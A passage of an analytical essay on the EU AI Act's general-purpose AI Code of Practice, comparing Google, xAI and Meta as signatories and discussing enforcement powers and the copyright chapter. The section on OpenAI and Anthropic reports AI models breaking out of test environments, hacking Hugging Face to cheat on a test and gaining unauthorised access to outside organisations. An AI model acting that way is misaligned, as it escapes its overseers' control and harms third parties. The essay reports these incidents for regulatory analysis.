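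However, Meta has become less open with its models, which weakens the best part of its case. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed model. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. Since then Meta has mostly published the weights of smaller or older models and kept the newest ones closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology.

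The Act treats these models quite differently:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Exempt from the documentation duties? | Systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | No | Very likely |
| Glimmer | August | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | Probably | Probably not |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Undecided at release | No, unless Meta opens it and it poses no systemic risk | Very likely |
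| Muse Wonder | October | Closed | No | Very likely |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open | Depends on its licence and on systemic risk | Depends on its training compute and capabilities |

The entries on systemic risk are estimates. Meta presents Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder as competitive with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost all models of that class exceed 10^25 operations. In Meta's own figures, the first Muse Spark ranks fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

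Glimmer, which Meta derived from Muse Spark, is much smaller, with 30 billion parameters. Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By that estimate, Meta would have had to train Glimmer on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a very large amount for a model of this size. Glimmer is therefore probably exempt, though the compute Meta spent producing training material with the larger model may also count.

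If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, the choice between open and closed weights would change very little about Meta's obligations under the Act. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the exemption for open-weight models does not apply to those with systemic risk, so Meta would have to give the AI Office full documentation and take a full set of safety measures either way. A month later, in October, Constantin nonetheless wrote that the choice would decide Meta's obligations.

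The exemption could matter for Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed for programming and for agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Kitson presents the release as a way to use the exemption, but quotes no one at Meta giving that reason. Wang spoke instead about offering good open alternatives and keeping the centre of open-source AI in the United States. The exemption would save Meta only a modest amount of work, because the company must prepare the same documentation for its closed models and so already has the staff and procedures. It must also publish a training data summary for every model, exempt or not. Meta (2026) has published one for Muse Spark, so it carries out at least some of the Act's duties without having signed the Code.

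Because Meta's flagship models are now closed, the difficulties specific to open weights apply mainly to models that are less likely to carry systemic-risk duties. For its most capable models, Meta is in much the same position as Google. It can monitor how people use Muse Wonder, filter the outputs and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The change doesn't affect Kaplan's arguments about legal uncertainty and scope, which always applied to other developers too.

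In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which Google joined the same month. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), who heads Meta's public policy in Europe, linked the decision to labelling work the company had begun in February 2024. Like Google, he warned that too many labels could overwhelm people and that the rules could add regulatory complexity for providers, and he promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code practical. The European Commission (2026) still listed Meta as a signatory on 18 November.

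So Meta does not object in principle to voluntary codes under the AI Act. Its refusal in 2025 was a judgement about the general-purpose AI code, or about the politics of that summer. Independent experts drafted both that code and the labelling code, and the Commission and the AI Board assessed both in the same way. The labelling code covers much less ground, though, and Meta was already doing a good part of what it requires. In 2026 Meta signed the labelling code, which it found acceptable, and criticised it publicly, as Google had done with the general-purpose AI code.

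### xAI as part of SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and made it the basis of its AI business. After the acquisition, the European Commission still listed the company as xAI, and as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only. Neither xAI nor SpaceX appears among the signatories of the labelling code, so by November 2026 xAI had signed up to less of the EU's codes overall than Meta had, at least if one counts codes rather than commitments.

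The acquisition could expose xAI to a larger fine. The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover, which would include SpaceX's income from launches and satellite internet if the Commission counts the whole group. SpaceX now also has to tell investors about such risks. In its first filing for a share sale, in May 2026, it named the EU AI Act as a particular regulatory risk for xAI, along with new laws on advanced AI in California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

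Those two state laws also deal with the safety of the most capable models, so xAI can use some of the work it does to comply with the EU's safety chapter to satisfy American regulators. This cannot have been its reason for signing in July 2025, when neither state had enacted its law, but it makes it easier for xAI to remain a signatory. The Copyright chapter offers no comparable benefit, and with a copyright case pending, xAI has little reason to reconsider its decision not to sign that chapter.

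## What signing changes in law and what enforcement has shown

The AI Act puts the same duties on Google, xAI and Meta, regardless of what each signed. Signing changes how a company proves compliance and what the AI Office focuses on when checking it. OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, were the first two companies publicly known to have come under pressure since enforcement began in August 2026.

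### How a signature works

To sign, a company emails the AI Office a form signed by someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. According to the European Commission, there is no deadline, so Meta could still sign. But the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, because it wanted to know who would follow the Code before the duties took effect. That request probably explains why Google and xAI announced their decisions in the last two days of July.

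Signatories may use the Code to show compliance, so the Commission focuses its supervision on whether they follow it. The Commission also promises to trust signatories more because they are open about the measures they take.

If the AI Office asks whether Google properly assessed the risk that a new Gemini model could help someone build a biological weapon, Google can hand over the Model Report it wrote under the Code. Officials can then compare the report with the steps in the Code. Meta, which did not sign, would first have to explain its own method and then show that that method satisfies Article 55.

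The signature alone is worth little, because a company that signs and then ignores the Code has nothing to rely on.

A company that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. It reasons that the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply and so needs more detail, including about later changes to their models.

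That reasoning is fair, since officials will have more questions about a method they haven't seen before. But the Commission expects Meta to measure itself against the Code even though it didn't sign, which gives some support to Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act. A gap between Meta's measures and the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. Meta can argue that its alternative works equally well or that the Act does not require the measure, but it has to do so for each gap, to the office that organised the drafting of the Code.

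Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That expectation goes further than the law, under which a non-signatory such as Meta has to comply with the Act but not with the Code's chapters. Mätzler may have been writing loosely, but his firm deals with the AI Office regularly, so his wording is weak evidence that officials already judge all providers against the Code.

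A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of showing compliance with the duties that chapter covers, but keeps it for the other chapters. A provider without a systemic-risk model may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it must specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to.

### Early lapses, withdrawal and updates

The Code came out shortly before the duties began, so the Commission accepted that signatories would need time for some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. If a signatory did not carry out every measure at once, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a broken commitment. It would assume good faith and help the company catch up.

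The European Commission gave no end date for this leniency. But it justified it by saying the Code had only recently been published, which is a weak reason seventeen months later. Mätzler says the grace period ended when enforcement began in August 2026, and that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission mentions no notice period or penalty. Google would then be in Meta's position.

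The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about the summer of 2027. The office may propose changes in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. Signatories can then read the new text and decide whether to sign it. This limits the risk Google took in 2025, because the AI Office cannot bind Google to new commitments by rewriting the Code.

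Without needing new signatures, the AI Office may issue guidance that clarifies concepts in the Code's existing text. Google's hope that the Code will work well "as applied" therefore depends more on guidance and daily supervision than on formal updates.

### Why signing gives no presumption of conformity

Following the Code gives model providers weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard. EU product law often requires authorities to presume that a product complies if its manufacturer followed a harmonised standard, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The AI Act offers model providers the same presumption only if they follow a harmonised standard. Articles 53 and 55 merely allow them to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Mishcon de Reya noted in July 2025 that following the Code creates no presumption of conformity with the Act, or with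 copyright or data protection law.

Following the Code is therefore only evidence of compliance. The AI Office could accept that Google followed every measure and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. This is unlikely in an ordinary case, because the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate, and Google would argue that it was entitled to rely on that finding. It is more likely if a model causes harm in a way the Code's drafters did not foresee.

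A company can break the Code without breaking the law. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out measures it has requested, but not for breaking the Code itself. A broken commitment matters mainly because the company loses the proof of compliance it had planned to use.

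Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine. This probably favours a signatory that made an honest effort, but the wording doesn't rule out a higher fine for a company that broke its commitments.

### The rules applied to Google, xAI and Meta

| | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and Security | None |
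| Proof of compliance on documentation | Transparency chapter | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Proof of compliance on copyright policy | Copyright chapter | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Proof of compliance on systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter | Safety and Security chapter | Other adequate means |
| Gap analysis against the Code | Unnecessary | Useful for documentation and copyright | Useful for every duty |
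| Extra requests because it did not sign | No | Possible on documentation and copyright | Possible on every duty |
| Public training data summary | The Act requires it | The Act requires it | The Act requires it |
| Place in the Signatory Taskforce | Open to it | Probably open to it | Not open to it |
| Highest possible fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

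Google's advantages over Meta are all procedural and are greatest for systemic risk, where xAI has the same advantage. In practice, xAI therefore differs from Google mainly in having to defend its own approach to documentation and copyright.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories discuss the Code with officials in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list. Membership is optional, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the group met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026, sixteen days before enforcement began, to discuss the Copyright chapter and the Safety and Security chapter.

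Through the Taskforce, a company can learn early what officials want, such as how much detail to include in a Model Report, and can make its case before they decide. Meta can still talk to the AI Office, but only on its own.

Rightsholders and campaign groups cannot become members either. They have the Advisory Forum instead, which also includes industry and academics. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, when it elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure. The companies that signed the Code thus began discussing what it means several meetings earlier.

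### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Before August 2026, a company could refuse to answer the AI Office's questions without risking a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote in reply to a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

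The Commission now has four main powers:

- It can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Refusing is enough for a fine, even if the company has done nothing else wrong, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
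- It can request measures from the provider, such as better safeguards. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- It can impose a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules, including those on access to models. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. Its evaluators can get every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity.

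In February 2025, several model providers said that giving outside evaluators deep access under the Code was a "red line". The Commission can now demand such access for its own evaluators under the Act, whether or not a company has signed the Code. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the evaluators must keep what they see confidential.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that a provider has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

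The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It does not need them to ask questions, test a model or request measures. Before fining a provider, it must send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, apart from other companies' secrets. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but it can reopen the case later, for example if it relied on misleading information when closing it.

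The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If a breach continues, the five years start only when the breach ends. A company could therefore still be fined for an early lapse that a small office missed at the time.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

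Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. The largest fine it could face in 2026 is therefore about $12 billion, or roughly eleven days of revenue. For a fine in 2027, the Commission would calculate the limit from Alphabet's 2026 revenue. Counting only Google's revenue would barely change the limit, since Google brings in nearly all of Alphabet's revenue.

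An actual fine would probably be far lower, because the Commission must keep it proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. No precedent yet shows how the Commission will use the range. An order to restrict or withdraw a Gemini model could hurt Google more than a fine, because Google builds Gemini into its search engine, phones and office software.

### The first requests for information

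The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more demanding than the title suggests.

Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* published an interview in which Virkkunen described them. Some developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety, covering three subjects:

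- **Security:** how the developers protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal them.
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company.
- **Monitoring:** how they keep watch on the use of a model after its release.

These subjects closely follow the Safety and Security chapter. Outside evaluation is the most informative one, because the Code goes further than the Act on it. If the AI Office asked only signatories about it, it was checking whether they kept to the Code, as the Commission had promised. If it also asked Meta, it was using the Code as a benchmark for a company that had rejected it. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so either is possible.

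More than 30 companies received questions about how they comply with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. By her account, the Commission did not choose them based on whether they had signed the code.

Only 21 companies have signed the Copyright chapter, so at least ten recipients of these letters have not signed it. More than ten have not signed if the Commission did not send a letter to every signatory. This doesn't show that non-signatories were more likely to receive a letter, because there are many more providers than signatories.

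Virkkunen did not name the companies in either group. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Google may therefore have received the safety questions, the copyright questions, both or neither.

The companies have to answer the Commission's requests for information. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and can fine it if it ignores both. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as writing that the Commission was ready to take every necessary step to make companies meet their obligations.

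### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of the new powers. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) explains that they did this to cheat on the test. A Claude model from Anthropic also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

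The Commission soon sharpened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but did not say it was planning to. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

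dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting, also on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

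In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

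A fine would face a serious legal objection because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubted in October that the Commission could act on the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Both sides have support in the Act. The exemption is broad, but Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. The objection is weaker for any model that was already on the market when the incident happened, because the exemption for testing applies before release. If the Commission goes ahead, the outcome will also affect Google, because it would show how far the duties apply to a developer's internal tests.

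### Whether signing has made a difference

The case of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that even signing the full code does not protect a company from formal requests, or from the risk of proceedings if something goes seriously wrong. It doesn't show that signing is useless, because the Commission promised signatories a different kind of supervision, not immunity, and warned non-signatories that they might get more requests.

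Testing that promise would require comparing signatories with non-signatories that have similar models and records, and the public evidence doesn't allow this. The Commission has not published a list of the companies that received requests, and the best-known requests concern two companies whose models hacked outside organisations. The Commission would have had reason to question those two whether or not they had signed.

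The best evidence that signatories are treated differently comes from Virkkunen's August interview. She said that not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Signatories have more opportunities for this dialogue, through the Taskforce and the reports they submit under the Code. But Virkkunen did not mention signing, and a non-signatory can also keep in close contact with the AI Office. Her account is consistent with the idea that companies that cooperate receive fewer formal requests, and signing is one way to cooperate.

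OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office still sent them formal requests because it wanted more than they had offered.

Signing the code might even increase a company's legal risk, because officials can compare its conduct with its promises. Only a breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine for that conduct, but detailed promises may make a breach easier to prove.

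Signing has so far given Google a modest legal benefit. The company has a recognised way of proving compliance and avoids the gap analysis. There is no public evidence yet on whether regulators have also asked it fewer or easier questions than Meta.

### Self-declarations and a small staff

Critics worry more about whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it than about unequal treatment. In November 2026 three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. As Uuk summarises it, they argued that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about how much computation a company used or the results of its safety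 tests.

The letter also asked the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It cited the latest models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, and incidents in which AI systems had attacked European IT systems. Officials may not yet have been able to confirm that European systems were attacked, because the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU.

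Signatories and non-signatories both report on their own compliance. Google writes its own Model Reports, and Meta, which did not sign, would write its own gap analysis. Self-reporting is a particular problem for how the Commission treats signatories, because it trusts them more based on what they disclose. If nobody checks those disclosures, a company could earn that trust with a well-written report. The Code's rules on outside evaluation reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the AI Office still needs people who can judge the evaluators' work.

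Stan reported at the end of July 2026 that the unit in charge of the new powers had 36 people. Earlier that year, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández says that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support. The figures of 36 and over 40 may refer to different dates or ways of counting, but either is small for a unit that has to understand the most advanced models of several very large companies.

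The Commission also gets outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, who advise on how to evaluate models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission appoints them for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities, so they add expertise more than full-time labour. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be especially valuable, because an employee can reveal that a company's report is false without the AI Office having to test the model.

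Virkkunen's figures do more to rebut the claim that the AI Office lacks technical staff than to meet the demand for verification. The Commission can legally inspect weights, source code and internal systems, so it does not have to accept a provider's word. In the OpenAI and Anthropic case, however, it said in December that it had so far sent only requests for information. These produce more statements from the companies, which officials can compare with documents and with each other. An independent evaluation of a model would be a much stronger check, and much of the critics' complaint will stand until the AI Office shows that it can carry one out.

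## Whether the Code departs from EU copyright law

Walker's first reservation was that the Act and the Code might depart from EU copyright law. Most of the Copyright chapter restates that law. The chapter adds a few procedural and preventive duties, and in several places it requires less of signatories than copyright law does. Google's best argument concerns models trained outside the EU, but it is directed more at the AI Act than at the Code.

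### The text and data mining exception

In the EU, anyone who copies a protected work needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. Developers make many copies when they train a model, because they have to download and store text and images before processing them. They rely on the exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790), which allows copying for text and data mining. The directive defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Companies may use the exception for profit without paying the rightsholder.

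The directive allows a company to mine a work if the company has lawful access to it and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine it. Rightsholders must express this reservation, known as the opt-out, in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for works published online. If a publisher does nothing, companies may mine its public pages.

EU lawmakers wrote Article 4 before chatbots such as Gemini existed, so it was unclear whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court found that training involves copying protected works, so a developer needs an exception. The text and data mining exception generally permits that copying, according to the summary of his view in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal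 de Justicia* (2026). He concluded that the three-step test does not change this result. That test is an international rule under which an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation and must not unreasonably harm rightsholders. His opinion does not bind the Court, and he warned that some of his views on training are provisional.

This exception is separate from the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy, which includes using state-of-the-art technology to find opt-outs. If a novelist thinks Google copied her book unlawfully, she sues in a national court. The AI Office checks whether Google has a suitable policy and follows it.

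The Code's recitals state that following the Copyright chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law, and that only the courts can interpret that law. The Code therefore can't change copyright law, so the useful question is whether signatories promised more than the law already required.

### The copyright policy and lawful access

The European Parliamentary Research Service counts 40 measures in the Code, five of them on copyright. Under the first, a signatory puts its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and assigns responsibility for it within the company. The Act already requires the policy, so only the format is new. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to publish a summary.

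The second measure bars a signatory's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, from getting around paywalls or other technical barriers. This restates the law, since Article 4 requires lawful access and a 2001 directive already protects such barriers.

Signatories must also keep their crawlers away from piracy sites. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that these are sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently, repeatedly and on a commercial scale. The Code provides for an EU web page that links to the official lists of these sites.

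This rule is easier to satisfy than the law. If a crawler copies novels from a pirate library on which no European court or authority has yet ruled, the company has kept its promise under the Code, but its access was probably unlawful, in which case Article 4 would not protect the copying. Szpunar also seems to exclude more sources than the Code's list does. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thinks developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.

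### Opt-outs

The third measure matters most to Google. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file that specifies which of a website's pages crawlers may fetch. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata inside an image file, but only if a standards organisation has adopted the method, or if the method is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

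Under Article 4, a rightsholder need only opt out in an appropriate manner. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office publishes third draft* (2025) reports that a German court read this broadly, so that even a statement in ordinary language could count as machine-readable. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and might accept a sentence in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Google could therefore follow the Code exactly and still infringe copyright by ignoring an opt-out that the Code does not cover. The Code's measure on opt-outs expressly preserves the right to opt out by any appropriate means.

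Two parts of the measure go beyond Article 4. A signatory must publish information about its crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and must offer rightsholders automatic notice when that information changes. A signatory that runs a search engine is also encouraged to ensure that a site's opt-out from training does not directly harm its place in the search index. The second part is plainly aimed at companies like Google, but they can ignore it without breaking any commitment.

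### Infringing outputs and complaints

Models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them. The fourth measure commits signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against this and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Copyright law forbids infringing copies but generally leaves companies to decide how to avoid making them, so a duty to install safeguards in advance adds to the law. The addition is mild, because a careful company would want them anyway. Even Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank that considered the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright, agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected works for users.

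The technical safeguards cover only "training content". Gemini can also fetch a news article from the web while answering a question, a technique called grounding. If Gemini copied the article's wording into its answer, the publisher might have a copyright claim, but the promise about safeguards would not clearly apply, because the article may never have been in the training data.

The fifth measure, which requires a contact point and a complaints procedure, is the clearest addition to the law. Signatories must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but may disregard any that are manifestly unfounded or repeat an earlier one. The procedure covers only breaches of the chapter's own commitments, so it is not a general way to have works removed from a model.

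### What the drafters softened

The third draft of March 2025 was already milder than the second. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) said the drafters had toned down the chapter's ambitions "quite a bit", and found it curious that a duty to have a policy on all of copyright law had shrunk to commitments mostly about crawling. Communia campaigns for wider public access to culture, so it would not usually side with large rightsholders.

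The final Code went further in the same direction by dropping the third draft's measure on data that a signatory obtained from others. It also weakened the stated purpose of the opt-out measure. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories were to act "in order to ensure" that they identified and respected opt-outs, and the wording is now "in order to help ensure". A lawyer could use this change to argue that one missed opt-out is not a breach. The commitment that follows hardly changed, though, since both versions require crawlers that read and follow robots.txt.

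The drafters weakened the rule on search engines the most between the first draft and the last. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024), providers were to ensure that excluding a crawler did not make a site harder to find in search engines. By July 2025 the drafters had reduced this requirement to the encouragement described above, although they had made some other commitments stricter by removing qualifiers such as "reasonable efforts".

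### Which departures Google may have meant

Google has not said which parts of the Code depart from EU copyright law, so any list of them is inference. The best evidence is the model providers' joint paper from February 2025, which suggests five possible departures.

- **The AI Office as interpreter of copyright law.** The final recitals leave interpretation to the courts. Officials still need some view of what the law requires when they check a copyright policy, so the worry has not disappeared entirely.
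- **A reversed burden of proof.** The final Code does not require signatories to show that they have not infringed, and people who complain must substantiate their complaints. This objection no longer has much of a target.
- **Opt-outs for individual works.** Signatories may have to respect metadata attached to a single image or song. But Article 4 already lets rightsholders opt out work by work, so this isn't a departure.
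- **Safeguards and complaints.** Both go beyond Article 4, but they are small burdens for a company that already handles removal requests on a very large scale.
- **Effect outside the EU.** This is the most serious candidate.

Google was right if it meant only that the Code contains duties that copyright law does not. But "departures" suggests that the Code conflicts with the law, and none of the five measures contradicts the directive.

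### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying done there. If Google copies a French novel onto servers in the United States to train Gemini, American law applies. Google relies there on fair use, a flexible defence that does not depend on whether the rightsholder opted out. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* that in June 2026 Google argued that training on the public web should remain fair use, and pointed to its opt-out controls, takedowns and paid deals for specialised content.

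Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty wherever the copying took place. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. But a recital only explains a law, and Article 53, which sets out the duty, does not mention training abroad.

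This leaves room for two readings. A provider can argue that a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" need only cover acts to which that law applies, which excludes copying in Iowa. The Commission can reply that the EU sets conditions for selling a model in Europe wherever it was trained, as it does for imported toys or cars. On the second reading, the French novelist still can't sue in Paris over copying in Iowa, but the AI Office can fine a provider whose policy ignores her opt-out. Since Google wouldn't want to train a separate Gemini for Europe, it would in effect have to respect European opt-outs everywhere.

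The Code applies the territorial principle inconsistently. Signatories are to check national copyright law before they carry out a relevant act "in the territory of the relevant Member State", but the crawling commitments have no territorial limit. A signatory therefore promises to follow robots.txt wherever its crawlers run, while Meta and xAI, which did not sign the copyright chapter, can still argue for the narrow, territorial reading of the law.

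Google made a concession here, but it probably makes little practical difference because Google already lets websites refuse Gemini training through robots.txt. Its objection in principle is reasonable, since lawmakers are using a market rule to achieve what copyright law alone could not. But they decided this in the AI Act, a year before the Code came out.

The Court may not soon settle whether EU law can protect works against training abroad. Szpunar addresses the issue in a separate part of his opinion, but he also advises the Court to reject all the questions about training as hypothetical.

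### The rightsholders' complaint

In July 2025, groups of authors, publishers and other rightsholders complained that the Code protects them too little. Their argument starts from a principle stated in the Code, that using a copyrighted work requires prior consent unless an exception applies. In practice, though, a signatory may take a work from the open web until the rightsholder finds a technical way to object, and many individual authors don't control the websites where their work appears.

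The chapter's text supports the complaint at several points besides the narrow rules on piracy and opt-outs. The biggest gap concerns data that others collected. If a signatory buys or downloads a finished dataset, the crawling measures don't apply unless someone crawled the data on the signatory's behalf. The Code says that copyright law still covers such data, but the signatory doesn't promise to check it. The chapter therefore offers little protection to a photographer whose pictures reached a model through a public dataset.

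Another weakness is that the chapter does not require signatories to delete copies they made before a rightsholder opted out, or to retrain a model. Signatories have to respect the opt-outs that their crawlers find when they visit a site.

Rightsholders also struggle to prove a breach, because they must substantiate their complaints but usually don't know what the developer copied. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar responds that they can consult the training data summary that the AI Act requires. However, the summary's level of detail is disputed.

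Finally, the chapter does not provide for payment. Here the rightsholders' objection is to Article 4, which lets companies mine works for free and which the thirteen experts had no power to amend. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar's opinion accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar nonetheless concluded that the exception applies.

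The text of the chapter supports the rightsholders' complaint more than Google's. It leaves out some of the ways protected works reach a model, while what it adds to the law is mostly administrative. The gaps do not make any copying lawful, because rightsholders keep all their rights in court. But they mean that the AI Office may accept conduct that a court would find unlawful, and that rightsholders have to pay to find out whether it is.

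### A publisher that wants Search but not Gemini

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes its articles for free and relies on advertising for revenue. It needs readers from Google Search but does not want Google to train Gemini on its articles.

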